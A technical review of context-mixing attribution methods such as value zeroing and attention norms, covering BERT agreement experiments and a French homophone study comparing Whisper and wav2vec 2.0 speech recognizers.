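The result is a matrix of the same shape as an attention map, but it takes more computation because each layer has to run once more for every position. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, call the method computationally heavy for this reason. In audio, analysts can reduce the number of runs by zeroing all the frames of a word together.

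A small example shows how the scores differ. Suppose a position has the vector (1, 1), which the residual connection preserves, and attends to two other positions with weights 0.7 and 0.3. Their values, after the output projection, are (0.1, 0) and (0, 2). Leaving out layer normalization and the feed-forward block, the layer's output is

$$(1,1) + 0.7\,(0.1, 0) + 0.3\,(0, 2) = (1.07,\ 1.6)$$

The attention norms are 0.07 and 0.6, which normalize to 0.10 and 0.90. For value zeroing, removing the first value leaves (1, 1.6), which points in almost the same direction as the original output, at a cosine distance of 0.0005. Removing the second leaves (1.07, 1), at a distance of 0.026. These distances normalize to scores of 0.02 and 0.98.

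| Score | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Attention norm | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Value zeroing | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Deleting the position | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The last row shows why value zeroing does not delete the token. Softmax weights sum to one, so without the first position the second would have a weight of 1 instead of 0.3. The output would become (1, 3), at a distance of 0.036 from the original. Deleting the second position would give (1.1, 1), at a distance of 0.030. The first position would therefore appear slightly more important, though its own contribution is tiny, because most of the measured change would come from the redistribution of attention. Mohebbi and colleagues make the same argument about altering a token's input vector, which changes its query and key and therefore the attention pattern under study.

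Value zeroing uses cosine distance, which measures changes in direction and ignores changes in length. If the second value in the example were (2, 2), removing it would shorten the output considerably but barely change its direction, because (2, 2) points almost the same way as the rest. Value zeroing would then score the two positions 0.75 and 0.25, while the attention norm would give 0.08 and 0.92. In BERT, the choice of distance seems to matter little. Mohebbi and colleagues repeated one of their tests with Euclidean distance and with a rank-based distance, and found the same pattern across layers.

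Normalization also removes information about the overall amount of mixing, so the scores show only which positions matter most relative to one another. If both values in the example were a tenth as long, the largest cosine distance would fall from 0.026 to 0.0004, but the normalized scores would still be 0.01 and 0.99. The context-mixing ratio, by contrast, would fall from 30 to 4 percent.

The two groups disagreed partly because their scores measure different things. Mohebbi and colleagues objected that the residual connection dominates the context-mixing ratio, even though the vector it carries already contains context from earlier layers. The objection is correct about the final representation, but it does not refute the ratio as a measure of how much context one layer adds.

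### Three tests on BERT

Mohebbi and colleagues evaluated the scores on sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another. They took the sentences from BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, the plural *pictures* requires *do* instead of *does*, so they masked *do* as the target word and treated *pictures* as the cue word. Five sets of such sentences, covering reflexive pronouns, determiners and verbs, gave 4,276 examples. The researchers used half to fine-tune a second copy of BERT to choose the right form and half for testing. The original model chose correctly in 96 percent of cases and the fine-tuned one in 99 percent.

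The first test measured cue alignment, the share of a score that falls on the cue word when BERT builds the representation of the masked target, and how high the cue ranked among all the words. Value zeroing gave the cue more weight than the other context-mixing scores did in every layer. Raw attention did worse than random scores because attention weights tend to concentrate on tokens such as separators, leaving less for the cue. The attention norm did clearly better than raw attention. Value zeroing also scored highest in RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two other text encoders.

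Adding the residual connection and layer normalization to the attention norm made BERT appear unable to use the cue at all. At least part of this result comes from how the extended score is calculated. It counts the residual connection as the target's contribution to itself, so if other positions supply only about a fifth of the total, the cue's share has to be small however BERT uses it.

Cue alignment also has the weakness, as a test, that a score would do best by putting all its weight on the cue in every layer, even if some layers did not use the cue. BERT's accuracy shows that the model as a whole uses the cue, but not which layers use it.

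The second test addressed this by comparing cue alignment with probing. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a property, here singular or plural, from a model's vectors. Mohebbi and colleagues measured how compactly the labels could be encoded with the help of each layer's vector for the masked word:

$$\text{compression} = \frac{N \log_2 K}{\mathrm{MDL}}$$

$N$ is the number of examples, $K$ is the number of classes (two here), and MDL is the length in bits of the shortest code the probe achieves. A probe that only guesses scores 1. In the fine-tuned model, compression rose from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9, the same layers where value zeroing gave the cue more weight.

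The third test measured faithfulness. They blanked out one word of the input at a time and recorded how far the probability of the correct form fell. They then combined each score across layers and checked whether it ranked the words in the same order as these drops in probability. The table gives the rank correlations for both tests.

| Score | Probing, pre-trained | Probing, fine-tuned | Blanking out, pre-trained | Blanking out, fine-tuned |
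|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Raw attention | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Attention norm | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Attention norm with residual connection | −0.35 | −0.24 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Attention norm with residual connection and layer normalization | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value zeroing leads in every column, but the evidence is weaker than the ranking suggests. The probing correlations compare values for only 12 layers, so a correlation of 0.65 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, and the difference from the attention norm's 0.52 could easily be chance. It is also unclear whether the correlation should be high, because once the masked word's vector contains the plural, the residual connection preserves it, and the probe can succeed in later layers that take nothing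 more from the cue.

Gradient-based scores estimate a token's importance from how strongly the output reacts to tiny changes in the token's vector. One such score had a correlation of −0.96 with probing in the pre-trained model. Mohebbi and colleagues concluded that gradients are unreliable for analysing single layers. The same reasoning complicates this conclusion, because the cue's own vector matters less in later layers if the plural information has already moved to the masked position.

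In the blanking-out test, value zeroing has the best result for the pre-trained model, but its correlation of 0.26 is still weak. Squaring it gives 0.07, so value zeroing accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in the ranking of the words. The best result for the fine-tuned model is 0.31, which corresponds to about 10 percent. The comparison is imperfect because blanking out a word changes the attention pattern throughout the model, which value zeroing avoids. Most words in these sentences also have no bearing on grammatical number, and the order among words with almost no effect may be largely noise.

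Combined value zeroing can perform much better on individual examples than on average. In "The pictures of some hat [were] scaring Marcus", with the verb masked, blanking out *pictures* removed nearly all of the fine-tuned model's confidence, and combined value zeroing also highlighted *pictures*. The gradient-based scores tended to highlight *hat*, and the attention-based ones the token at the start of the input.

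### Combining layers with rollout

For the blanking-out test, Mohebbi and colleagues used Abnar and Zuidema's rollout to combine scores across layers. Rollout captures indirect paths by multiplying the scores of successive layers. If 60 percent of an intermediate word's mixture comes from the cue in one layer, and 50 percent of the target's mixture comes from that word in the next, the cue's rollout score for the target is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent, even though neither layer links the two directly.

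This calculation makes sense for shares of a mixture, but value zeroing scores are normalized changes of direction, which are not guaranteed to multiply in the same way. The blanking-out correlations therefore test value zeroing and rollout together, and a failure of either would lower them.

Rollout on raw attention also relies on Abnar and Zuidema's equal split between attention and the residual connection. The values of 1.3 to 61.3 percent in BERT-base show that no fixed share can suit all positions. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) replaces the constant with a share for each layer:

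$$A_\ell = \lambda_\ell W_\ell + (1-\lambda_\ell) I$$

Setting $\lambda_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}$ gives the original rule, and setting $\lambda_\ell = 1$ leaves out the residual connection. The new version replaces the arbitrary $\tfrac{1}{2}$ with a value measured from the model itself, and does this for current language models such as Qwen3. It still uses only one value per layer, which is an average over positions that may differ widely.

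### Zero as a replacement value

Setting a vector to zero is meant to remove its information. But a model may never encounter a zero vector in normal use, so its output could change because the input is unusual as well as because information is missing. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that an unusual zero can itself send a strong signal to the next component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) likewise says that zeroing is typically outside the range a network has learned to handle, unless it was trained with randomly skipped layers.

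Instead of zeros, an analyst can insert the average vector over many inputs, a vector from another input, or a constant chosen to do the least damage. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that the first two remove only what varies between inputs. Zeroing also removes what is constant, which matters for value zeroing. If all value vectors consisted of one large common vector plus small differences, zeroing a position would mainly remove its share of the common vector, and the score would largely follow the attention weight.

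Averages can also fail as replacements. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computed a separate average for each position in the prompt and noted that the average for the last position in the longest prompt came from that prompt alone, so it contained the information it was supposed to remove.

Whether zeros or averages do more damage depends on the network. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) cut a language model down to the parts needed for one task, and had to keep more components when the others were replaced with zeros instead of averages. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeros damaged an image classifier less than averages did, possibly because the classifier's units were often at zero in normal operation.

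The choice of replacement value can also change which explanation method looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods for locating the parts of a language model that produce a behaviour. Gradient-based methods that did well when the test replaced values with those from a contrasting input did much less well when it replaced them with zeros. A method that ranks high in a test with zeros may therefore not rank high with other replacements.

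Most of these experiments replace the whole output of a head or a block. Value zeroing is a milder intervention because it removes only one position's term from the attention-weighted sum and leaves the residual connection and all other positions in place. An extreme effect is therefore less likely, especially when the attention weight on that position is small, but zero is still not a neutral value.

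The most direct check is *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* by Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024). They studied short biographies in which two to six words reveal a person's gender, and had the model predict the last pronoun. Besides value zeroing, they used a method they call value patching. They reversed the genders in a copy of each text, so that *actor* became *actress*, and stored the copy's value vectors. They then ran the original text, replaced one word's value vector in one layer with the stored one, and measured how far the probability of the correct pronoun fell. Like value zeroing, this leaves that layer's attention weights unchanged, but the replacement is a vector the model produced rather than zeros.

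Both methods showed that BERT relied mainly on the first cue in the text, while GPT-2, which predicts each word from the preceding ones, relied mainly on the last. This agreement is good evidence that the main pattern was not an artefact of using zeros. It also shows that the cues that most influenced the target's representation had the most influence on the prediction. The attention norm results were consistent with value zeroing, while raw attention and rollout on raw attention showed no clear pattern.

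### Redundant positions and fixed attention

Value zeroing removes positions one at a time, so it can miss information that several positions share. Suppose two cue words each contribute 0.8 toward a feature in the feed-forward block that switches on fully at 0.5. Removing either cue leaves 0.8, so the feature would stay on and both cues would score close to zero. Removing both together would switch the feature off. Zeroing groups of positions would reveal this redundancy but require many more runs.

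The BLiMP sentences largely avoid this problem because only one word determines the answer. In the biographies used by Amirzadeh and colleagues, each cue would be enough on its own. The low scores of the later cues in BERT show that removing one of them had little effect while the others remained, not that BERT would ignore a later cue if it were the only one. Value patching has the same limitation because it also changes one word at a time.

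Value zeroing keeps the attention weights fixed, so it doesn't measure how much attention a word draws away from other words. Its score is computed at the output of the layer, so it also doesn't measure how the word changes attention in later layers. Huang and Chan build this distinction into their tests of explanations for the language models Llama and Mistral. After altering the input, they either let the model recompute its attention or use the weights from the original run. They regard the second version as a local test of what the words contribute in the original context. Value zeroing is local in the same sense, so a word with a low score can still have a large effect when it is removed from the input.

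These objections have no complete answer because nobody knows the correct scores. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* acknowledges that there is no gold standard for what happens inside a model and relies instead on several independent tests. It argues that sentences with a known cue at least provide a firm expectation about which word should matter. However, all three tests use the same agreement sentences, which makes them less independent.

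### Later comparisons in text models

Research since 2023 has mostly confirmed that vector lengths improve on raw weights, but has also found cases where raw attention does well. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods by how well they helped another model learn to translate. They extracted a map of word importance from a trained translation model and fed it into the attention of a new model during training. A map that captured how source words relate to the translation should improve the new model's translations.

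Raw attention and value zeroing were both among the best three methods when the maps came from Marian-MT, a small translation model. Value zeroing was best throughout when the maps came from the much larger mBART. For French to English, it raised the BLEU score from a baseline of about 27 to 63.0, while attention raised it to 59.7. For German to English, however, the attention maps from mBART made translation worse in three of the four ways of feeding them in.

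These gains differ from ordinary improvements in translation because Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the maps with access to the translation that the new model had to produce. A map could therefore convey information about the answer. They also found that maps were more useful when a transformer could reproduce them easily, and attention maps were the easiest to reproduce. The experiment shows that attention contains useful information about word correspondence, but it provides weaker evidence about whether attention reflects the original model's reasons for a prediction.

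Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, criticized the norm-based measures for ignoring direction. If two positions contribute long vectors that point in opposite directions, both get a high attention norm although they cancel out. Their alternative measures how far each contribution points along the attention output $o_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij} \tilde{v}_j \rangle}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert \tilde{v}_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\, \cos(o_i, \tilde{v}_j)$$

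Here $\tilde{v}_j$ is the value vector after the output projection. The scores sum to one, and a score can be negative when a position's contribution opposes the result. In the worked example above, the scores are 0.01 and 0.99, close to value zeroing's 0.02 and 0.98. Computing them requires no extra run of the layer.

They tested the measures on four language models with seven to eight billion parameters by zeroing the projected values of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens in every layer. If a measure ranks tokens well, removing the highest-ranked ones should harm prediction a great deal and removing the lowest-ranked ones should harm it little. Multiplying raw attention by vector length improved the results, and including direction improved them further. Raw attention did worst even though they excluded tokens that attract attention without contributing meaning, which favoured it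 because removing such tokens would have hurt its results disproportionately. However, the test inserts zeros, so it shares the weakness of value zeroing, which was not among the four measures they compared.

Huang and Chan pointed out that some tests used in such comparisons keep each word with a probability equal to its score, so a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text and can look better for that reason alone. They adjusted the scores so that all methods kept the same expected number of words. In their comparison, which included value zeroing and raw attention, no method was consistently best at identifying a set of words that preserves the model's prediction.

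## The French homophone study of 2023

The BERT experiments tested value zeroing on sentences in which one known word determines the form of another. Later in 2023, Mohebbi and colleagues used the same kind of dependency in spoken French. With homophone pairs such as *livre* and *livres*, they could check the scores against an expected result and compare encoder-only recognizers with Whisper. They concluded that encoder-only models mix the spoken cue into the target's vectors, while Whisper handles most of the agreement in its decoder.

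### The sentences and the models

The recordings came from Common Voice, a public collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. Mohebbi and colleagues used only the 26-hour French test set, because the two wav2vec 2.0 models had already been fine-tuned on the other parts. They ran a parser over the transcripts to find three kinds of agreement.

| Cue | Target | Utterances | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
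| determiner | noun | 720 | *une*, *vie* ("a life") |
| subject pronoun | verb | 257 | *on*, *trouve* ("one finds") |
| determiner and noun | verb | 23 | *les enfants*, *révoltent* ("the children revolt") |

To exclude plurals that sound different from the singular, the researchers left out nouns ending in -*al* or -*ail*, such as *cheval* ("horse", plural *chevaux*), and irregular nouns such as *œil* ("eye", plural *yeux*). Verbs had to be in the present or imperfect tense, with endings that sound alike, as in *trouve*, *trouves* and *trouvent*. The researchers kept only the 1,000 utterances in which all five models had transcribed both the cue and the target correctly.

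Nearly three-quarters of these utterances pair a noun with its determiner, which usually comes directly before the noun or is separated from it by one adjective. The study therefore mostly covers context from just before the target and provides little evidence about longer distances.

Pronouns are less reliable cues than determiners. *Il* ("he") and *ils* ("they") sound the same before a consonant, as do *elle* and *elles*. Before a vowel, the plural *s* becomes an audible /z/, as in *ils ignorent* ("they do not know"), one of the study's examples. Speakers run this /z/ into the verb, so alignment software could assign it to either word. If the software assigns it to the verb, the supposedly ambiguous target includes a sound that marks it as plural. The published selection rules exclude neither case, and the paper gives no count of either.

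One example of the third pattern is also odd. In *le club et Alexander se séparent* ("the club and Alexander part ways"), the marked cue, *le club*, is singular, but the verb is plural because the subject has two parts. Only 23 utterances are of this kind, so such errors can hardly have affected the averages.

The five models were Whisper base, small and medium, with 6, 12 and 24 layers in both the encoder and the decoder, and two wav2vec 2.0 encoders with 24 layers each. One wav2vec 2.0 encoder was XLSR-53, and the other, called XLSR-1 in the study, was pretrained on 7,000 hours of French alone. Both were then fine-tuned for French speech recognition with CTC, but the Whisper models were not.

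### From frames to words

To score words instead of frames, Mohebbi and colleagues first had to know which frames belonged to which word. They used the Montreal Forced Aligner, a program that matches a known transcript to a recording and gives the start and end time of each word. A time $t$ in a recording of duration $D$ with $T$ frames then corresponds to frame

$$f = \left\lceil \frac{t}{D} \times T \right\rceil$$

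For Whisper, $D$ is always 30 seconds and $T$ is always 1,500 because of the padding. A word that lasts from 1.20 to 1.57 seconds therefore runs from frame 60 to frame 79.

This step assumes that the frames recorded during a word still represent that word after many layers of mixing. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) supports the assumption for HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English. Both encoded substantial information about a word's identity in the frames aligned with it.

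Mohebbi and colleagues computed three kinds of score:

- Within-encoder scores measure how much the frames of one word contribute to the frames of another.
- Within-decoder scores measure how much an earlier text token contributes to a later one.
- Cross scores measure how much the encoder's frames contribute to a text token through cross-attention.

Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of positions of the target word $i$, and $\mathcal{J}$ the set of positions of the contributing word $j$. In the encoder these are frames, and in the decoder they are the tokens of each word, often just one. The word-level version of raw attention is the average weight over all pairs of positions and all heads $h$:

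$$\mathrm{Attn}(i, j) = \operatorname*{mean}_{n \in \mathcal{I},\; m \in \mathcal{J},\; h}\ \alpha^h_{nm}$$

For two average words of 19 frames in a wav2vec 2.0 layer with 16 heads, this reduces 5,776 weights to one number. The attention norm replaces each weight with the length of the vector that it contributes:

$$\mathrm{AN}(i, j) = \operatorname*{mean}_{n \in \mathcal{I},\; m \in \mathcal{J},\; h}\ \left\lVert \alpha^h_{nm}\, v^h_m\, W^h_O \right\rVert$$

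This version counts each head separately, so heads whose outputs point in opposite directions both raise the score. They would partly cancel in the version that Kobayashi and colleagues used for text, which adds up the heads before taking the length.

For value zeroing, Mohebbi and colleagues set the value vectors of all frames of word $j$ to zero at once, recomputed the layer, and averaged the change over the target's frames:

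$$\mathrm{VZ}(i, j) = \operatorname*{mean}_{n \in \mathcal{I}}\ \left[\,1 - \cos\left(\tilde{x}_n,\ \tilde{x}_n^{\neg j}\right)\right]$$

The paper's formula averages cosine similarity, which is highest when nothing changes. Taken literally, the formula would give the highest scores to the words with the least effect. Cosine distance, which the original method uses, fits the paper's description of the score as a measure of how much each frame has changed.

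Zeroing a whole word at once also captures information that its frames share. However, the value zeroing formula does not divide by the number of frames in $\mathcal{J}$, so a long word can score higher than a short one just because zeroing it removes more of the layer's input. French determiners are short, so this probably lowers the cue's score relative to longer words.

The researchers then divided each score by the sum over all words in the sentence, so that the scores for each target add up to one. The cue's share is its cue contribution. Suppose the scores for *livres* in *Elle a perdu les livres* were 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, in word order. The cue contribution of *les* would be 0.30, compared with 0.20 if all five words counted equally. The calculation excludes frames that belong to no word, such as pauses and Whisper's padding.

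### Where the cue enters

In XLSR-53, the cue contribution was highest in the middle of the network, notably at layers 10, 12 and 15. In a copy of the model with random weights, it was low and nearly constant across layers. The peaks therefore result from training, not simply from the cue's position next to the target.

In Whisper-medium's encoder, by contrast, the cue contributed about as much as in a randomly initialized copy, except for slight increases at layers 19 to 21, 23 and 24. The cue contributed strongly in the decoder. Mohebbi and colleagues compared the within-decoder and cross scores and attributed this mainly to self-attention, which operates on the written cue. In their example, *On y trouve un aéroport* ("There is an airport there"), *on* contributed strongly to *trouve*, and *un* to *aéroport*, in layer 10 of the decoder. The other models in each family showed the same patterns.

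Value zeroing and the attention norm largely agreed, though value zeroing gave the written cue more weight in Whisper's decoder. Both scores use the same attention weights and value vectors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. Raw attention was almost uniform across layers and hardly distinguished the cue, though averaging over so many frames and heads may have contributed to this.

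The decoder scores are harder to interpret than the encoder scores. A decoder predicts each token from the vector at the preceding token's position, so in *les livres*, Whisper predicts *livres* from the vector at *les*. Mohebbi and colleagues say they used the row for the time step at which the model generates the target. Taken literally, this is the row for *les* whenever the determiner comes directly before the noun, and the score measures how much the determiner contributes to its own position. If they instead used the row for *livres* as an input token, Whisper had already produced the spelling, and the mixing came too late to affect it. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the cue determined the plural spelling.

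### Reading number from the target

If mixing brings the plural from *les* to *livres*, the target's vectors should encode it. Mohebbi and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on each layer's target vectors to distinguish singular from plural, and measured its accuracy with threefold cross-validation.

In both wav2vec 2.0 models, accuracy spiked in the middle layers, notably at layer 10, where the cue contribution was also high. The models then carried the information to the final layer with little loss. In Whisper's encoders, accuracy rose gradually with depth, and in Whisper-medium it jumped at layer 20, one of the layers with a slightly higher cue contribution. The best support for the scores in this experiment is that accuracy jumped at layers where the cue contribution was higher.

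The same probe is almost uninformative about the decoders, where accuracy was close to 100 percent even with random weights. *Livre* and *livres* are different text tokens, and even an untrained network preserves some trace of its input token. The classifier could therefore learn which tokens were plural even if the vectors contained no evidence of agreement.

A weaker form of this problem may affect the encoders. Some nouns are nearly always plural, such as *gens* ("people"), so a classifier that recognizes the word can often guess its number. The random-weight baseline does not rule this out, because training also improves the representation of word identity. Assigning each noun to either the training or the test data would remove the shortcut, but Mohebbi and colleagues do not mention doing this.

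### Removing the cue

Context mixing scores describe single layers. To test the models as a whole, Mohebbi and colleagues removed the cue from the input and measured how far the probability of the correct target fell:

$$\Delta = p(y_t \mid e) - p(y_t \mid e \setminus e_t)$$

$y_t$ is the target, $e$ the original input and $e \setminus e_t$ the input without the cue. For the wav2vec 2.0 models, they silenced the cue in the recording. Whisper receives the cue in both the recording and its text prefix, so they silenced the spoken cue, replaced the written cue with an unknown token (blanking), or did both. In each case, they supplied the rest of the original transcript up to the target.

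| Condition | Spoken cue | Written cue | Whisper's confidence | wav2vec 2.0's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| silence cue | removed | present | little change | large drop |
| blank cue | present | removed | large drop | not applicable |
| silence and blank cue | removed | removed | large drop | not applicable |

As a control, the study also silenced the target itself, which should lower any recognizer's confidence. The results were averages over each model family, so they do not show whether the larger Whisper models relied more on the spoken cue than the smaller ones.

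Silencing complements the layer scores well for wav2vec 2.0 because it removes the cue before any processing, including the wide convolution that mixes frames before the first transformer layer. The drop in confidence also helps address the possibility that singular and plural nouns sound slightly different. Silencing the determiner leaves the noun's sound intact, so confidence should have stayed high if that sound had been enough to tell singular from plural.

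The study did not include a run that silenced a word unrelated to the target, so some of the drop could come from the unnatural gap in the recording. Whisper hardly reacted to the same gap, but its decoder could also use the written text, and its much larger and more varied training data may have made it less sensitive to interruptions.

### Does Whisper leave agreement to its decoder?

Silencing the spoken determiner could not by itself show whether Whisper uses it, because the decoder still had the written *les* in its prefix. The result shows that the spoken cue is dispensable when the written one is available. Whisper might still use the spoken cue when the written one is missing.

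The blanking condition tests this more directly. Confidence fell sharply even though the recording still contained /le/, so the audio did not fully make up for the missing word.

However, the unknown token is unusual input and could lower the model's confidence in any next word, singular or plural. Whisper's vocabulary can spell any text from bytes, so the model should not have encountered this token in training. The researchers report no run in which they replaced an unrelated word with the unknown token. They also measured only the probability of the correct form, so their results don't show where the probability lost by *livres* went. If it went to *livre*, the model was missing information about number, but if it went to unrelated words, the unknown token may have disrupted the decoder.

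Replacing *les* with *le* in the prefix would be a better test, because *le* is an ordinary word that can precede *livre*. With the recording unchanged, the decoder would receive a singular determiner in the text while the encoder received a plural one in the audio. If the model switched from *livres* to *livre*, that would show that the written cue outweighs the spoken one.

The condition that removed both cues partly solves the problem of the unknown token, because that token is present with and without the spoken cue. If Whisper had been using the spoken determiner in place of the written one, silencing it too should have reduced confidence further, but Mohebbi and colleagues report the same drop in both conditions. This is the strongest evidence that Whisper made little use of the spoken cue, though confidence may already have been so low after the written determiner was blanked that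 it could not fall much further.

Low cross scores for the cue are weaker evidence than they seem, because the encoder may already have moved the plural information to the frames of *livres*, where zeroing the frames of *les* in cross-attention would not remove it. The within-encoder scores suggest that the encoder moved little of it, but they also rise slightly in the late layers, where the probe finds more number information. The gap between the probe's accuracy in the encoder and the decoder shrank as the models grew, so large Whisper encoders may move more of this information between frames than the average suggests. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found by intervening in Whisper that its encoder also carries contextual expectations, which can bias the transcript toward a likelier word.

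The experiments thus support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. When Whisper has already written the determiner, its decoder gets grammatical number mainly from that text and gains little from the determiner's audio. The experiments do not establish that the encoder carries no information about agreement, or that the decoder could not learn to use the encoder's information if the preceding text were less informative.

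The comparison with wav2vec 2.0 also does not isolate the effect of a decoder, because the models differed in their training task, their training data and whether they had been fine-tuned on French. A CTC model without an external language model can spell *livres* correctly only if its final frames encode the plural, so selecting correct transcripts almost guaranteed that the final layer would succeed. The new findings about these models are that the spoken determiner matters for the choice and that much of the information arrives in the middle layers.

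### Correct answers and single cues

Selecting correct transcripts gave Mohebbi and colleagues a reason to expect that the models used the cue. But a model can also be right because it defaults to the more common spelling. If *vie* is much more frequent than *vies*, a model that always writes *vie* will get most singular examples right without using the determiner. Keeping only words that all five models got right probably favours such easy cases. It also removes the errors, which could have shown whether the cue contributes less when a model gets the number wrong.

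Mandarin, where many words share a pronunciation, shows how much recognition can depend on frequency. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mandarin Humorous Homophone Recognition and Disambiguation in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested Whisper-v3 and Qwen3-ASR, a newer recognizer, on 85,706 occurrences of homophones. They measured character errors within the homophones only, in percent:

| Recognizer | Common forms | Uncommon forms |
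|---|---|---|
| Whisper-v3 | 6.43 | 24.74 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 2.19 | 13.56 |

Both models made several times as many errors on uncommon forms as on common ones. Rare words can be harder for other reasons, and the comparison does not include rare words without homophones. Still, the difference is large enough that a correct homophone should not automatically count as evidence that a model used context. Jin and colleagues also built a correction system that proposes alternative spellings and selects the one that fits best. It lowered Whisper's error rate on uncommon forms to 20.39 percent, but raised Qwen3-ASR's error rate on common forms from 2.19 to 3.42 percent by changing correct words.

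Comparing pairs of French recordings would show whether a model uses the determiner as a cue or relies on how frequent each spelling is. An analyst could record *le livre* and *les livres*, insert the same recording of the noun after both determiners, and check whether the noun's spelling changes. A model that relies on frequency would spell the noun the same way both times.

Mohebbi and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers a single French phenomenon with one cue per target. Even in these sentences, though, that cue may not be the only sign of number. An adjective between determiner and noun takes a silent *s* in the plural, as in *les petites maisons* ("the small houses"). Once Whisper has written *petites*, its prefix contains a second plural cue, which remains when *les* is blanked. A later verb may also help an encoder, which processes the whole recording. *Le livre est* ("the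 book is") and *les livres sont* ("the books are") also differ audibly after the noun. With such additional cues, the effect of removing the determiner would understate the models' use of context, and a low cue contribution would not necessarily mean that a model ignored agreement.

### Homophones in other languages and newer recognizers

As of October 2026, no one appears to have repeated the French experiments in another language or on newer recognizers. The closest follow-up is *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, by de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), including Mohebbi and Zuidema from the French study. They trained six 12-layer encoders on 831 hours of Dutch: two wav2vec 2.0 models, two HuBERT models from the first training round and two from the second. None of the models received transcripts before the homophone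 test, so the study addresses whether the ability to tell homophones apart depends on fine-tuning for recognition, which the French study left open.

The test used 2,326 triplets of words with the same phonetic transcription. Words A and X also had the same spelling, while B was spelled differently. Many pairs differed in number, such as *brigade* and *brigades*, or in tense. The researchers averaged each word's frames into one vector and counted how often A was closer to X than to B, where chance is 50 percent.

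All six models did better on the test than a wav2vec 2.0 model trained only on non-speech sounds. In the wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT models, information about words and syntax was mostly concentrated in layer 7 of 12, a similar relative depth to layers 10 to 15 of 24 in XLSR-53. In the second-round HuBERT models, abstract information peaked earlier than information about phonemes, syllables and word forms, and declined in the final layers.

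The similar depth is suggestive, but the Dutch test does not show that the models used a cue. It compares finished vectors and does not trace which words contributed to them. The vectors for two occurrences of *brigaden* may also be similar because the occurrences tend to have similar surroundings, whether or not the model uses those surroundings to determine number. All the test recordings came from one speaker, so differences between voices could not affect the comparison, but other voices remain untested.

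De Heer Kloots and colleagues also warn that words with the same phonetic transcription may not sound exactly alike. Tseng, Ernestus and colleagues (2026), in *Letters hide the truth from our eyes*, found such differences in 14,000 occurrences of 35 English homophone pairs, such as *wait* and *weight*, from American television news. The words' meanings in context partly predicted these differences, which remained after controlling for duration. A model could therefore separate some homophones by small acoustic differences. The English findings don't establish whether *livre* and *livres* differ in this way, and for wav2vec 2.0 the silencing experiment suggests that the noun alone is not enough to tell them apart.

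Other studies changed the context around a fixed or ambiguous sound. *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (2024) examined words whose sounds shift toward those of a neighbouring word. Before the ambiguous sentence, the researchers placed either a sentence that favoured one interpretation or an unrelated sentence, to control for the effect of having any context at all. Acoustic information outweighed context even when the context's meaning favoured a word that matched the sound less well. In true homophones, the acoustic evidence is nearly equal for both words, so context can have more influence on which word is chosen.

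*HearInContext* (Gao, Tian and Suo, 2026) presents the largest controlled comparison, a benchmark of 3,764 Mandarin and English cases. In its example, a shopping-list request could be for *flour* or *flower*. An earlier conversation about baking favours *flour*, and one about gifts favours *flower*. The recording is the same in both cases, so a change in spelling must come from the context. This design avoids the main weakness of selecting correct transcripts.

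The context consisted of an assistant's written replies, in three versions. The implicit context supported the target word's meaning without using the word or its homophones, the explicit context contained the word, and the unrelated context was about a different subject. The table shows the percentage of times each recognizer produced the target, with Mandarin before English.

| Recognizer | No context | Implicit context | Explicit context |
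|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 40.6 / 43.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 45.0 / 43.3 | 65.7 / 66.2 | 79.3 / 87.5 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 45.4 / 44.0 | 71.8 / 73.7 | 83.2 / 90.8 |
| VibeVoice-ASR-7B | 43.8 / 39.9 | 70.9 / 69.7 | 89.0 / 91.6 |
| Seed-ASR | 43.7 / 38.4 | 67.0 / 61.0 | 84.0 / 74.1 |

A recognizer that always gives the same transcript for the same recording can match only one word in each group of homophones, which limits it to 49.3 percent in Mandarin and 49.6 percent in English across the whole test set. The results without context are close to this limit. All four models that received context scored well above it, so they must have used the context.

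Contexts that named the target word helped more than contexts that only implied it. For Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the difference was 11.4 percentage points in Mandarin and 17.1 in English. Part of the gain from naming the target may come from copying a word that has just appeared. In the French study, Whisper's written cue is a different word from the target, so the decoder has to apply a grammatical rule rather than copy the cue.

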